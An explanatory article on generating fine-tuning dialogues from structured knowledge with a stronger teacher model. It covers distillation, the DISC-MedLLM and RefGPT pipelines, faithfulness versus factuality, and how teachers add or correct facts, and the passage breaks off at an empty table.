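# Using a Stronger Model to Turn Structured Knowledge into Fine-Tuning Dialogues: Rewriting, Verification and Inherited Errors

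## What is this method, and why use it?

Rewriting structured knowledge as dialogue is a way to prepare training data for a language model. A developer who wants a model to know a field, such as drug interactions or a company's products, starts with a knowledge base, which is an organised store of facts about that field. The developer passes the facts, called entries, one at a time to a strong language model (the teacher), which writes each one up as a conversation between a user and an assistant. The developer then trains a smaller model (the student) on the conversations.

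Some entries are question-answer pairs, such as a question from a health forum and the reply it received. Others are triples, which record a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. *Knowledge Graph Finetuning Enhances Knowledge Manipulation in Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example (cancer, may cause, weight loss). Triples that share subjects and objects form a knowledge graph, which lets a program follow links from one fact to the next, for example from "cancer may cause decreased resistance" to "decreased resistance may cause persistent fever".

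The training step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its original training on a vast body of text gives it a general command of language and many facts. SFT continues that training on a much smaller set of examples, each pairing an input with the answer the model should give. Whether that answer is true or false, SFT adjusts the model's internal numbers to make each token of the answer more probable after the text that precedes it.

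### Why developers rewrite the entries

People write to chatbots in ordinary language. A user might say that they have lost six kilos since the spring and ask whether it matters. To reply usefully, the model has to find the relevant fact, put it in context, use the right tone and handle the next question. A student model trained only on triples such as (cancer, may cause, weight loss) has not been trained to do any of this.

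Question-answer pairs are closer to conversation, but they usually stop after one exchange. *SMILE* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2023), which used PsyQA, a Chinese collection of questions and answers from a mental-health forum, argues that a single reply is often too little for someone in distress. The forum replies also repeatedly addressed the "thread starter", a term people rarely use in conversation, so the researchers had to remove such language before they could use the text. *Baize* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) likewise criticizes Alpaca, an early student model from Stanford, because its training examples were all one turn long.

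According to *KEFT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), training a model directly on a small body of specialist text leads to over-fitting, where the model fits the particular passages too closely, and to forgetting, where it loses some of its general ability with language. *KEFT* instead has a language model extract the separate facts from the text, write questions about each fact, and then write the answers with the fact in view. Chen and colleagues think bare question-answer pairs are also poor training material, because the student can pick up the format of the answers without the reasoning that connects them. They had a language model write an explanation for each pair from the relevant triples. With small training sets, this raised accuracy by 8.7% on average over the bare pairs. However, the explanations also added facts that the pairs lacked, so fuller wording cannot account for the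 whole gain.

A developer could leave the model unchanged and have software look up the right entry each time a user asks a question. Li and colleagues preferred fine-tuning because lookup depends on a search engine precise enough to find the right passage. The developer could also collect real conversations, but those are often private, and paying people to act them out is slow. Qiu and colleagues cite ESConv, a crowdsourced set of emotional-support dialogues, which reached only 1,053. Xu and colleagues generated 111,500 dialogues with ChatGPT for about $100, and that low price explains much of the method's popularity.

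### Learning from text and learning from probabilities

Training a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher" model is usually called distillation, and the practice predates chatbots. Swift and Psounis (2026), in *KDFP*, trace it to Buciluă and colleagues, who in 2006 used a large model to generate synthetic data for a smaller one. In the version that became standard for neural networks, introduced in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), the student learns to match the teacher's output probabilities.

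Those probabilities carry more information than the answer alone. Hinton and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that, shown a BMW, may assign a tiny probability to "garbage truck" but a far smaller one to "carrot". The student can learn from the difference which things resemble each other. In their tests on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In another run, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After a single adjustment for how rarely it guessed "3", the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, although it had learned about them only from the probabilities the teacher gave for images of other digits.

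For a language model, the quantity to minimise at each position in the text is

$$L_{\text{match}} = -\sum_k q(k)\,\log p(k)$$

where $q(k)$ is the teacher's probability for token $k$ and $p(k)$ is the student's. Now suppose the developer can see only what the teacher wrote. The full set of values $q(k)$ is out of reach, and the best available stand-in is 1 for the token $y$ that the teacher chose and 0 for everything else. Every term but one drops out:

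$$L_{\text{text}} = -\log p(y)$$

This is the ordinary SFT objective, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Training on a teacher's dialogues is therefore distillation without most of the information in the teacher's probabilities. A teacher that gives "Canberra" a probability of 99% and one that gives "Canberra" 55% and "Sydney" 45% can write the same sentence, which trains the student identically in both cases. The teacher's uncertainty is lost unless the teacher states it or the developer samples many answers.

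The loss is tolerable for at least some tasks. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) ran a machine translation teacher over the training sentences, kept its best-scoring translation of each, and trained the student on those. In the German-English experiments, a top translation held only about 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. Even so, students trained on these translations did better on that language pair than students trained to match word probabilities, and about as well on Thai-English.

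Companies that sell access to a proprietary model generally provide its text output but not its internals, so text-only distillation is the only kind possible with such a teacher, as Swift and Psounis note. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes SFT on the teacher's responses as the standard approach in this case.

A developer should also read the chosen provider's current terms before generating anything, because some providers object to certain uses of distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method in general but accuses three rival laboratories of breaking its terms of service by extracting Claude's capabilities through fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Google have also warned about rivals distilling their models, according to TechNews' *爬別人的資料叫「合理使用」，自家模型被抄卻喊侵權？* (2026).

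In classical distillation, the teacher is the source of the knowledge. A developer with a knowledge base instead wants the entry to supply the facts and the teacher to supply only the prose. But the teacher has also learned many facts of its own, and there is no setting that stops it from using them.

### From the teacher's memory to supplied facts

In an early project, *Self-Instruct* (December 2022), Wang, Kordi and colleagues started from 175 hand-written tasks. They showed GPT-3 eight at a time and had it invent new tasks and answer them without an outside source. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the resulting 52,000 or so instructions, so teacher and student were the same model. One of the researchers examined a sample of 200 and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct and acceptable.

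Training still raised the model's score for overlap with reference answers from 6.8 to 39.9 on a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks. Before training, GPT-3 had mostly produced irrelevant or repetitive text, so much of that gain probably came from learning to respond to instructions. A model can learn to do that from examples with many wrong answers, but it can't learn facts such as the right dose of a drug that way. The result therefore offers little reassurance to anyone who wants to teach a model the contents of a knowledge base.

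Baize applied the same idea to dialogue in April 2023. Xu and colleagues gave ChatGPT a "seed", usually a question from Quora or Stack Overflow, and had it write both sides of a conversation on that topic. For a healthcare version, they took seeds from MedQuAD, a collection of medical questions and answers, and produced about 47,000 dialogues. The prompt included the seed but not MedQuAD's vetted answer, so the medical content came from ChatGPT's memory. Xu and colleagues relied on a report that ChatGPT handled questions about cancer as well as the US National Cancer Institute did.

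The alternative, writing from supplied facts, appeared in the same month as *Self-Instruct*. *SODA* (Kim, Hessel and colleagues, 2022) began with triples about everyday social life, such as the fact that a person who moves a step closer to a goal first needs to take the first step. A template turned this triple into plain sentences and named the person Madeleine. GPT-3.5 expanded the sentences into a short story in which a coach encourages Madeleine, then wrote the conversation between the two. Filtering reduced the initial 2.2 million dialogues to about 1.5 million.

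Human annotators looked at 100 samples from SODA and found the original triple in 88 of them. That is encouraging, but they were only checking whether the fact was present, and a dialogue can contain its seed fact along with any number of invented details. SODA was meant to invent details about fictional people such as Madeleine, so those details can't misinform anyone about a real person. In dialogues generated from a medical knowledge base, invented details could be false medical claims.

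In May 2023, *SMILE* gave the teacher a complete question and answer to work from. Its prompt told ChatGPT to act as a psychologist and dialogue rewriter and turn the pair into at least ten exchanges between a help-seeker and a supporter. The published collection has 55,165 dialogues. Supplying the text also made the output more varied: in sets of 500 dialogues, the *SMILE* prompt produced 111,662 different two-token sequences, compared with 32,281 for a fixed prompt with no source text. The prompt sets requirements for topic, layout, length and emotional support, but it doesn't forbid the supporter from adding advice that wasn't in the original answer. Later projects went further, among them DISC-MedLLM, which drew on a medical knowledge graph, and RefGPT, which told the teacher to keep to a reference text.

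### Faithful and factual

Once an entry supplies the facts, there are two ways for a dialogue to go wrong. A statement is faithful if the entry contains or implies it. A statement is factual if it is true in the world, whatever the entry contains. Take an invented entry with a mistake in it:

*Australia. Capital: Sydney. Currency: Australian dollar.*

| Answer in the dialogue | Faithful | Factual |
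|---|---|---|
| "You'll be paying in Australian dollars." | Yes | Yes |
| "The capital is Sydney." | Yes | No |
| "The capital is Canberra." | No | Yes |
| "The capital is Melbourne." | No | No |

A teacher that writes "Canberra" corrects an error in the knowledge base using what it learned in training, without flagging the change. That is useful here, but if the entry is a price that changed last week or a guideline that doctors have just revised, the same habit replaces correct information with outdated information. Whether a developer should want strict faithfulness therefore depends on whether the knowledge base or the teacher is more reliable on the subject, and the answer can differ from one entry to the next.

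The distinction also determines which errors a check can find. A check that compares the dialogue with the entry will accept "Sydney" and reject "Canberra", while one that compares it with an atlas will do the opposite.

Most real cases are less obvious than a wrong capital. A teacher may add something true that is not in the entry, such as the number of Australian states, and that is unfaithful too. It may also drop a qualification. If an entry gives a dose for adults and the assistant recommends it to everyone, the entry does not support that recommendation. Greetings and sympathy make no claims about the subject, so the developer can let the teacher write them freely.

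### The stages

A full pipeline has seven stages, though a project may skip some or change their order.

1. Select the entries. Kim and colleagues kept triples about social situations and left out those about physical objects.
2. Convert each entry into text the teacher can work from. Errors can creep in even here. Qiu and colleagues cut their question-answer pairs at 1,800 characters to fit ChatGPT's limits at the time, so 757 of them lost their endings before the teacher saw them.
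3. Rewrite the text as a dialogue. The teacher does this, following a prompt that sets out the speakers, the format and perhaps the limits on what it may add.
4. Vary the wording, speakers or situation, so that the student meets a fact in more than one form.
5. Check the results. Simple rules can catch a dialogue that is too short or has a speaker missing. For meaning, developers often use a judge model, a language model that grades or checks text; in SODA, GPT-3.5 judged its own dialogues for whether they still implied the starting event.
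6. Correct or discard what fails. Chen and colleagues compared each sentence of an explanation with the triples and had the teacher try again if more than 30% of the sentences conflicted with them. People can also make corrections by hand. In a source-verified audit they check individual claims against an authoritative outside source, which can expose mistakes in the knowledge base itself.
7. Train the student. From version 1.5 on, Baize learned only from the assistant's side of each conversation, with the user's side as context. Any falsehood left in the assistant's lines is now part of what the student practises, and if the student picks it up, it becomes an inherited error.

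## How does a database entry become a training dialogue?

DISC-MedLLM, a Chinese medical chatbot, is a good example to follow from start to finish because its developers published the prompts they gave the teacher. Bao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DISC-MedLLM*, wanted a model that had reliable medical knowledge and would question a patient over several turns, as a doctor does. Their main teacher was GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT. Their student was Baichuan-13B-Base, an open model with about 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Both models are long out of date, but developers writing such prompts today have to make the same decisions.

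### The training data

Only about a tenth of the examples came from a knowledge graph.

| Data | Examples | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten consultations | 420,000 | Doctor-patient exchanges from online forums |
| Knowledge-graph dialogues | 50,000 | Disease entries in CMeKG, a Chinese medical knowledge graph |
| Preference samples | 2,000 | More forum exchanges, rewritten under human supervision |
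| Exam material | 8,000 | MedMCQA, a set of English medical exam questions |
| General conversation and instructions | 34,000 | Two general-purpose collections |

For the rewritten consultations, GPT-3.5 kept the patient's questions and rewrote the doctor's replies. It made the language more uniform and the tone gentler, and removed mentions of things a chatbot can't do, such as looking at a scan or booking an appointment. For the preference samples, Bao and colleagues chose about 2,000 records by hand and had GPT-4 rewrite several of them. They corrected those rewrites and gave them to GPT-3.5 as examples to imitate.

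Bao and colleagues list domain knowledge as the only ability the graph dialogues were meant to teach, and leave conversational skill and bedside manner to the other data. The graph, CMeKG, covers more than 10,000 diseases, nearly 20,000 medicines and more than 10,000 symptoms. The researchers sampled diseases from it so that the mix of hospital departments, which the graph records for each disease, matched the mix in real consultations. The student model therefore gets more examples from the fields patients ask about most, but few from the others.

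### The two prompts

GPT-3.5 processed the sampled entries in two steps. In step 1, it turned the facts about a disease into pairs, each with an "instruction" (a question or request) and the "knowledge" that answers it. In step 2, it turned each pair into a dialogue with one question and one reply.

In the step 1 prompt, the researchers first tell GPT-3.5 that it is a robot that only produces JSON, a text format that software can read easily. They then supply the facts about the disease and ask for one to eight pairs, with more pairs for fuller entries. No pair may go beyond the supplied facts, and every instruction must be answerable from them. The instructions should be one or two sentences long and repeat as few verbs as possible. The knowledge must be only a statement from the supplied information.

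The request in this prompt for knowledge that provides "additional information" is ambiguous. In context, the phrase probably means information missing from the instruction, but a model could interpret it as allowing added facts.

Stricter instructions can help a model preserve the meaning of an entry when turning it into text. *OMNIA* (2026), a project on filling gaps in knowledge graphs, used a language model to turn 500 candidate triples into sentences. With a one-line request, the model changed the meaning of 8% of them. With a longer prompt with instructions to convert each triple as it stood, valid or not, and to avoid rephrasing false facts or using negatives, it preserved the meaning of all 500. However, writing one sentence per triple is a much narrower task than writing a dialogue.

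In step 2, the teacher receives the pairs but not the entry they came from. Bao and colleagues prompt it to write a question that a patient, a relative, a doctor or another professional might ask, with enough context to make sense by itself. The teacher then plays a professional AI medical assistant and answers from the pair "and your own knowledge" (translated from the Chinese), which it was not allowed to use in step 1.

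Several of the detailed rules push the same way:

- The reply should be based on the knowledge in the pair, but the teacher may borrow from the other pairs supplied with it. Since these may describe the same disease, this is the least risky of the permissions.
- If the knowledge is long, the teacher should mention the parts it considers important. It can therefore drop a qualification as well as add a claim.
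- The reply should run to between three and eight sentences and be as detailed as possible. A pair may contain a single short statement, so the teacher has to find the rest of the reply somewhere.
- The assistant should be friendly, patient and polite, explain any diagnosis, and add more useful information and advice.

Bao and colleagues describe the process very differently in the body of the paper. They warn that relying on a model's own knowledge is dangerous in healthcare, and state that all the medical knowledge in their data comes from the graph and from real doctors. "The role of ChatGPT is to rewrite rather than generate," they write. They let it elaborate on "non-essential information", but their example, further detail about the causes of a condition, is medical knowledge that a patient may act on.

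The claim is a fair description of the step 1 prompt, but it fits step 2 only in the weaker sense that the reply should centre on the graph's fact. The prompt for the 420,000 rewritten consultations also asks for extra information and advice, and Bao and colleagues show the teacher's additions to one of them in blue. They describe no check on the finished graph dialogues, so we don't know how many of the 50,000 contain medical claims that GPT-3.5 added, or how many of those claims are wrong.

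### One entry, from start to finish

An invented example shows how the two prompts work together. Suppose the graph holds this entry:

*Allergic rhinitis. Also called: hay fever. Department: ear, nose and throat. Symptoms: sneezing, runny nose, itchy eyes. Cause: pollen. Medicine: loratadine.*

In step 1, the teacher might produce three pairs:

| Instruction | Knowledge |
|---|---|
| Describe the symptoms of hay fever. | The symptoms of hay fever are sneezing, a runny nose and itchy eyes. |
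| What brings on hay fever? | Pollen causes hay fever. |
| Name a medicine for hay fever. | Loratadine is a medicine for hay fever. |

Every statement is faithful to the entry. The teacher has used the alias, as the prompt allows, and has left out the department.

In step 2, the stronger model turns the pair about medicine into a dialogue in which a parent says their four-year-old son has hay fever and asks what he could take. The assistant replies in seven sentences.

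| Sentence in the reply | Taken or added |
|---|---|
| "I'm sorry your son is having such an uncomfortable spring." | Added, but makes no medical claim |
| "Loratadine is a medicine for hay fever." | Taken from the entry |
| "Pollen causes the condition." | Taken from the entry, through another pair |
| "Loratadine blocks histamine, a substance the body releases in an allergic reaction." | Added, and true |
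| "The usual dose is 10 mg once a day." | Added; true for adults, but double the usual dose for a child of four |
| "Keeping the windows shut when there is a lot of pollen should help too." | Added, and sensible |
| "If he is no better in two weeks, please take him to an ear, nose and throat clinic." | The entry gives the department; the two weeks are added |

The reply follows the style and length rules in step 2, and a reader would probably find it helpful. The dose it gives is dangerous because it is correct for most people who take the drug. The teacher was not given a dose, and the prompt encouraged it to be thorough.

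The department is in the entry but in none of the pairs, so the teacher supplied the clinic in the last sentence from its own knowledge, which happened to match the entry.

A stricter step 2 would give the teacher the full entry and tell it to add no medical claims of its own. Only the first three sentences of the reply would remain, just enough to meet the minimum length. The reply would be safe but lacking in detail, and the parent would still need to find out the dose. Bao and colleagues wanted fuller replies. To get them without relying on GPT-3.5's memory, they would have needed more detailed entries, with doses by age, for example.

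### What the tests measured

Bao and colleagues tested DISC-MedLLM on 1,362 multiple-choice questions from China's medical licensing exam and 270 from a postgraduate entrance exam. They compared it with GPT-3.5 and two other 13-billion-parameter models: HuatuoGPT, a Chinese medical model, and Baichuan-13B-Chat, the general chat version of the model they started from. The table gives average accuracy across the six parts of the test, with and without a few solved questions in the prompt.

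| Model | With solved examples | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 49.6% | 40.2% |
| DISC-MedLLM | 39.8% | 37.6% |
| Baichuan-13B-Chat | 29.9% | 38.7% |
| HuatuoGPT | 28.9% | 24.3% |

DISC-MedLLM comfortably beat the other medical model, whether or not the prompt included solved examples. The comparison with Baichuan-13B-Chat is more revealing because both models began as the same base model. DISC-MedLLM scored about ten points higher than Baichuan-13B-Chat with solved examples and one point lower without them. If it had simply learned more medicine, it should have kept its lead without the examples. This difference suggests that much of the gap reflects how the two models handle the test format, and DISC-MedLLM had trained on about 2,000 multiple-choice questions.

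In the other test, GPT-3.5 played a patient and talked to each model for three rounds. GPT-4 then scored the transcripts from 1 to 5 for proactivity (asking for missing information), accuracy, helpfulness and language. On 73 cases built from real medical histories, DISC-MedLLM averaged 4.69, the highest of six models. HuatuoGPT averaged 4.68 and GPT-4 itself averaged 4.64.

Its narrow lead came from proactivity, where it scored 4.64 against HuatuoGPT's 4.40 and GPT-4's 4.15. For accuracy it scored 4.47 and came fifth of the six, behind Baichuan-13B-Chat (4.58) and its teacher, GPT-3.5 (4.53). The graph dialogues can't have taught the student to ask follow-up questions, since each one ends after a single reply. It more likely learned that from the real consultations.

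GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 took the top two places on two further sets of 120 questions each, in which most patients had a clear request. DISC-MedLLM tied with HuatuoGPT on one set and beat it on the other. GPT-4 judged accuracy from its own knowledge throughout, because the scoring prompt contained the conversation and the criteria but no reference answer.

Neither test isolates the effect of the knowledge graph. The student trained on the graph dialogues and more than 400,000 other medical examples, and Bao and colleagues report no version trained without the graph dialogues. To measure their contribution, a developer would train a second student on the same mixture, with the graph dialogues replaced by an equal number of other examples. Both students would answer questions about the sampled entries and about entries absent from both training sets. A third student, trained on dialogues that GPT-3.5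 wrote about the same diseases without access to the entries, would show whether the graph contributed anything that GPT-3.5 could not supply on its own.

### From one exchange to several

Putting single question-answer pairs in a row isn't enough to make a longer conversation. Each question would repeat its full context, as if the user had forgotten the previous answer, and the topics might come in a strange order.

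*S2M* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses both problems with three components. It starts from SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia passages with separate questions about each. One example is a passage about the botanist Asa Gray, who published a pamphlet defending a book in terms of theistic evolution. SQuAD supplies one question, about what the pamphlet defended.

A generator writes more question-answer pairs about the same passage, covering details such as what Gray did in America and what the pamphlet was called. It discards pairs that look too easy or too unreliable and merges near-duplicates. A "reassembler" then extracts triples from the passage, such as (Asa Gray, published, a pamphlet), and links them into a small knowledge graph. It matches each pair to a triple and follows the links to order the pairs, starting with what Gray did, then what the pamphlet defended, and finally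 what its title was.

Finally, a rewriter makes each question depend on the ones before it. For example, "Asa Gray" becomes "he", and "the pamphlet published by Asa Gray" becomes "the pamphlet". To train the rewriter, Li and colleagues reversed an existing dataset in which people had expanded conversational questions so that they made sense alone.

The rewriter changes only the questions. The answers are still extracts from the passage, which leaves far less room for invented facts than step 2 of DISC-MedLLM does. Answers can still be wrong if the generator chose the wrong extract, and they will sound stilted in a chat.

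The researchers tested the converted data on QuAC, a set of human conversations about Wikipedia passages. They scored models by F1, which measures word overlap between an answer and a reference answer. The model DeBERTa scored 74.7 when trained on QuAC alone. Adding SQuAD in its original single-question form raised that to 74.9, and adding the converted version raised it to 75.6. The conversion seems to have helped a little, although the converted version also included the generator's new questions, which may explain some of the gain. DeBERTa could see the passage during the test, so the result measures how well it followed a conversation about a text, not how well it remembered facts.

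In *CoDi* (Huber, Einolghozati and colleagues, 2024), Meta researchers instead started from whole documents and planned the shape of each conversation before writing it. Their plan is a graph whose nodes are types of turn, each with its own prompt, and whose edges give the probability that one type follows another. Software samples a path through the graph, and the teacher, Llama 3 70B, writes one turn at a time using the document and the conversation so far. Some prompts require a link to an earlier turn, such as a pronoun that refers back to it.

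Huber and colleagues compared three students with 1.4 billion parameters, all trained on the same documents. One learned from complete human conversations, one from only the opening exchange of each, and one from synthetic conversations. On CoQA, a test with short factual answers, they measured recall, the share of the reference answer's words that the student produced. When each student had to continue from its own earlier answers, the one trained on opening exchanges scored 73.7, the one trained on synthetic conversations 81.8, and the one trained on complete human conversations 82.5.

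On QuAC, which has longer answers, the F1 scores were 30.8, 38.4 and 41.0, so the synthetic conversations closed most of the gap. Part of that gap may come from the amount of training data, because cutting every conversation after its first exchange also removes most of the questions.

A third option is to split up the question. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), GPT-4o breaks a school maths problem into separate facts. The user gives the goal in the first turn and then supplies the facts one by one, while the assistant holds back its answer. For the final turn, the researchers have the student model solve the complete problem ten times and keep only the correct solutions. Splitting the problem doesn't change its answer, so software can check the last turn against the original. This method suits problems with one definite answer better than medical advice.

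A conversation can also follow the links in a knowledge graph, and *ProKG-Dial* (2025) builds its multi-turn dialogues from one. In the hay fever example, a user could ask what brings on hay fever and then what to take for it. "It" is clear only from the earlier question, so a later check has to cover the whole conversation, not just the last reply.

### What newer pipelines do differently

Won, Kook and Jo (*Think Like a Doctor*, 2026) also use a medical knowledge graph, but they have two copies of a model talk to each other, whereas Bao and colleagues had one model write both sides. Their graph links 338 diseases to symptoms, causes and risk factors taken from the decision trees in medical textbooks. They combine it with real, de-identified emergency-department records.

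One copy of GPT-4o-mini plays the patient and answers from a record, describing symptoms vaguely, as real patients often do. The other copy plays the clinician. It receives the correct diagnosis and the surrounding part of the graph, including other diseases with the same symptoms, but must act as if it doesn't know the answer. It works from the conversation, not the patient's record, so it has to ask about the patient's symptoms. At each turn it writes out its reasoning, then asks a question or gives a diagnosis. Having the diagnosis keeps the dialogue moving toward the correct answer, but it may also make the reasoning look more directed than it would in a real consultation.

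Won and colleagues openly let the clinician use its own medical knowledge. They varied how strongly they told it to rely on the graph according to how much of the patient's record the graph covered. Bao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same permission for every entry, however complete.

The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, still receives the relevant part of the graph after training, so it learns to use entries in a conversation and does not have to memorise them. Won and colleagues tested the student on 275 patient records before and after training, using the same graph and the same component to select from it. The student named the correct diagnosis first in 17.3% of cases before training and 25.0% after, and the average conversation fell from 12.4 turns to 6.9. This comparison isolates the effect of training far better than anything in *DISC-MedLLM*, although the accuracy is too low for the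 model to diagnose patients unaided.

They measured the graph's value separately, using GPT-4.1-mini without fine-tuning. The model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 14.2% of cases without the graph and 21.8% with it.

Developers have also changed how often they check the text as the teacher model produces it. *SocraticRepair* (Kopytskyi, Seyedebrahimi and Yang, 2026) creates dialogues in which a tutor helps a student repair a faulty program. Each entry holds the faulty program, a correct version and a set of tests. GPT-5-mini writes a teaching plan and then plays both the student and the tutor. Verifier models check the plan, each turn and the finished dialogue, and any failure triggers up to three new attempts. Whenever the student proposes new code, software runs it.

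This produced 1,213 dialogues from 419 programs, far fewer than the 50,000 in DISC-MedLLM. Running the code also gives Kopytskyi and colleagues a check that doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. Developers of medical dialogues have no equivalent, but they can make each supplied fact easier to find. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), the model that writes the conversations must mark the sentence containing the guideline's recommendation, so a reviewer can go straight to it. In the hay fever reply, such a marker would point to the sentence about loratadine, but the reviewer would still have to notice the dose.

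Some developers have people check the structured material before a model turns it into conversation. For *MedRoundsQA* (2026), which turns medical exam questions into consultations, three resident physicians corrected the case records that GPT-4o had extracted from the questions. *MedRoundsQA* is a test set, however, and training sets are usually much larger. *From Solver to Tutor* (2026) produced both a test set and a training set for school maths tutoring. Human reviewers checked the plans for the 4,600 test dialogues, while a language model checked the plans for the 150,000 training dialogues.

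## Does the teacher keep to the entry when told to?

DISC-MedLLM's second prompt invited the teacher to add its own knowledge. A developer can forbid this instead, and recent models obey almost perfectly when the entry is a single fact and the output is a sentence or a short answer. They are less reliable when writing at length from a long text, which is often closer to what writing a dialogue involves.

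### RefGPT and its 98%

In *RefGPT*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tried to stop the teacher from inventing facts by giving it so much material that it wouldn't need to. Each dialogue starts from a reference, either an article from Wikipedia or the Chinese encyclopedia Baidu Baike, or code from GitHub. With GPT-4 as the teacher, they produced 100,000 dialogues about general knowledge and 76,000 about programming.

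The prompt contains the reference, some instructions and then a dialogue template with a numbered slot for each turn. Each slot gives the speaker, a word count and a note on the content. In one example, the user asks a question in 100 words, the assistant answers in 200 with a detailed explanation, and the user follows up "from the perspective of real life". Yang and colleagues chose this layout because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often produced the wrong number of turns when asked for a specific number, but were good at filling in slots. Software draws the word counts at random around a set average. It also discards any reference shorter than 80% of the planned dialogue, so that the teacher doesn't need to pad.

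The published prompt doesn't forbid outside facts. It instructs the teacher to expand on the reference "and its relevant topic" and to answer in as much detail as possible, "offering further explanations or examples". This can lead the teacher to add outside facts, as in a sample dialogue about Joomla, a program for building websites. The assistant tells the user that WordPress is easier to use and has a larger community, but the part of the reference that Yang and colleagues print mentions WordPress only in a ranking of competing products.

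To measure truthfulness, the researchers took 1,000 Wikipedia passages and had GPT-4 write a question and answer about each. GPT-3.5 then wrote dialogues by three methods, two of which gave it no passage. GPT-4 checked each dialogue against the passage and failed any with even one factual error. Two people checked a sample of 50 dialogues per method in the same way.

| Method | What GPT-3.5 received | Passed by people (50 dialogues) | Passed by GPT-4 (1,000 dialogues) |
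|---|---|---|---|
| RefGPT | The passage | 98.0% | 97.5% |
| Self-Instruct | The question, plus three question-answer pairs about other passages | 54.0% | 50.2% |
| Baize | The question | 50.0% | 47.2% |

Supplying the facts clearly helps, since the gap is far too wide to be chance and some of the failures are plainly real errors. Without the passage, GPT-3.5 listed Piers Morgan as a judge on the fifth series of *Britain's Got Talent*, although he had left the year before. The 98% figure is less certain, because it means that 49 dialogues out of 50 passed, and the true rate could be as low as about 90%. GPT-3.5 wrote the test dialogues but GPT-4 wrote the published ones, so neither score applies to the dataset that other developers can download.

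The larger problem is that Yang and colleagues measured faithfulness to the passage rather than truth. A dialogue that repeats a mistake from the passage still passes, and they acknowledge that RefGPT reproduces any errors in its references. A true statement that is missing from the passage can also count as an error, which may have lowered the scores of the two methods that had no passage to follow.

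GPT-4 was also inconsistent about such additions. It rejected a dialogue about Scoat Fell, a hill in the English Lake District, partly because the assistant recommended routes that weren't in the passage. Yet it approved a dialogue in which the assistant called the morel mushroom's flavour nutty, earthy and slightly smoky, although the printed part of that passage doesn't mention flavour.

Yang and colleagues also tested RefGPT with "noisy" references. When meaningless HTML formatting tags made up 20% of the reference, the pass rate fell from 96.5% to 94.8%. This is useful for anyone who collects text from websites, but the test didn't measure how false facts affect the output, because the tags contain no claims that the teacher could repeat.

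In another, more encouraging experiment, they asked GPT-3.5 for three replies of 300 words each but supplied references only half or a quarter of that total length. The pass rate hardly changed (96.2% and 97.3%), because GPT-3.5 wrote shorter replies than requested, mostly keeping to the reference rather than the word count.

GPT-4 caught a small error in a dialogue about the basketball player R. J. Hampton Jr. According to the passage, he announced a transfer to Montverde Academy in Florida but then decided to return to Little Elm. In the dialogue, the assistant says that he transferred to Montverde, "where he continued to excel and earn multiple honors". The teacher treated the planned transfer as if it had happened and made up achievements there. This contradicts the passage, although people who announce a transfer usually do transfer. A ban on outside facts might have removed the honours,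 but it would not necessarily have prevented the first mistake, which was a misreading of the passage.

### Teachers that correct the entry

*OMNIA* had the opposite problem, a model that improved on its input. Its system proposes new triples for a knowledge graph, some of them false, and a language model then judges which are valid. In some tests, Mistral-7B, a small open model, first turned each triple into a sentence. If Mistral corrected a false triple while doing this, the judge would assess the corrected version and might let the false triple into the graph.

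Mistral-7B changed the meaning of 8% of the 500 triples when given a one-line request, and of none when given the longer prompt, which told it to convert each triple "as is", valid or not.

The result is striking for such a simple change, but a perfect score on 500 sentences still allows for a true error rate of up to about 0.6%. The researchers had refined their prompts over several rounds, and they don't explain how they judged whether a sentence had kept its meaning. The longer prompt also differs from the one-line request in several ways, so it's unclear which phrase made the difference.

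A model can correct a triple because both the prompt and its original training influence the probability of each word it generates. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 4 Scout a triple that dated the Battle of White Mountain, fought near Prague in 1620, to 2013. The prompt made "2013" more probable, but the model's training favoured "1620". Although the prompt told it to preserve every date exactly as given, the model wrote 1620, which was factually correct but unfaithful to the triple.

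The instruction can also be ambiguous. Someone who asks for a sentence about a battle normally wants a true one, so a model trained to be helpful may assume a wrong date is a mistake and correct it. That would explain why it helps to tell the model that the triple may be invalid and should not be changed.

### How often memory wins

Such corrections were rare in the experiment by Kochelka and colleagues. They built 2,847 small sets of triples from local Czech and Slovak knowledge. Some sets were true, some were false because the researchers had swapped in other real names, places or dates, and some described invented people and places. Nine open models turned each set into text in four languages. The researchers instructed the models to use only the triples, omit nothing and infer nothing.

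The judge model, Kimi K3, scored each text for faithfulness from 1 to 5. On matched sets, the average was 4.49 for true input and 4.44 for false input. For the two largest models, the averages were 4.94 and 4.92. Even this small difference may come from the judge, which scored texts based on true triples higher than human raters did.

The researchers then added a paragraph that told the models to treat every triple as authoritative, even if it contradicted what they knew. This made almost no difference overall (a change of −0.01), though Llama 4 Scout's average fell by 0.19. Telling models that the triples are authoritative seems to help little when the prompt already bans additions and inferences.

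But local Czech and Slovak facts are an easy test of this conflict, because a model can't prefer its own memory of a fact it never learned. The best model was right only 54% of the time when asked to sort the triples into true, false and fictional. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) used 450 questions on subjects from obscure to famous, many of them about films and books. Each model saw a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director, and then answered the question. The table shows how often it gave the false answer in four versions of the test, the last two of which used 100 of the questions.

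| Model | False sentence, then question | Model answers first, then sees the false sentence | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
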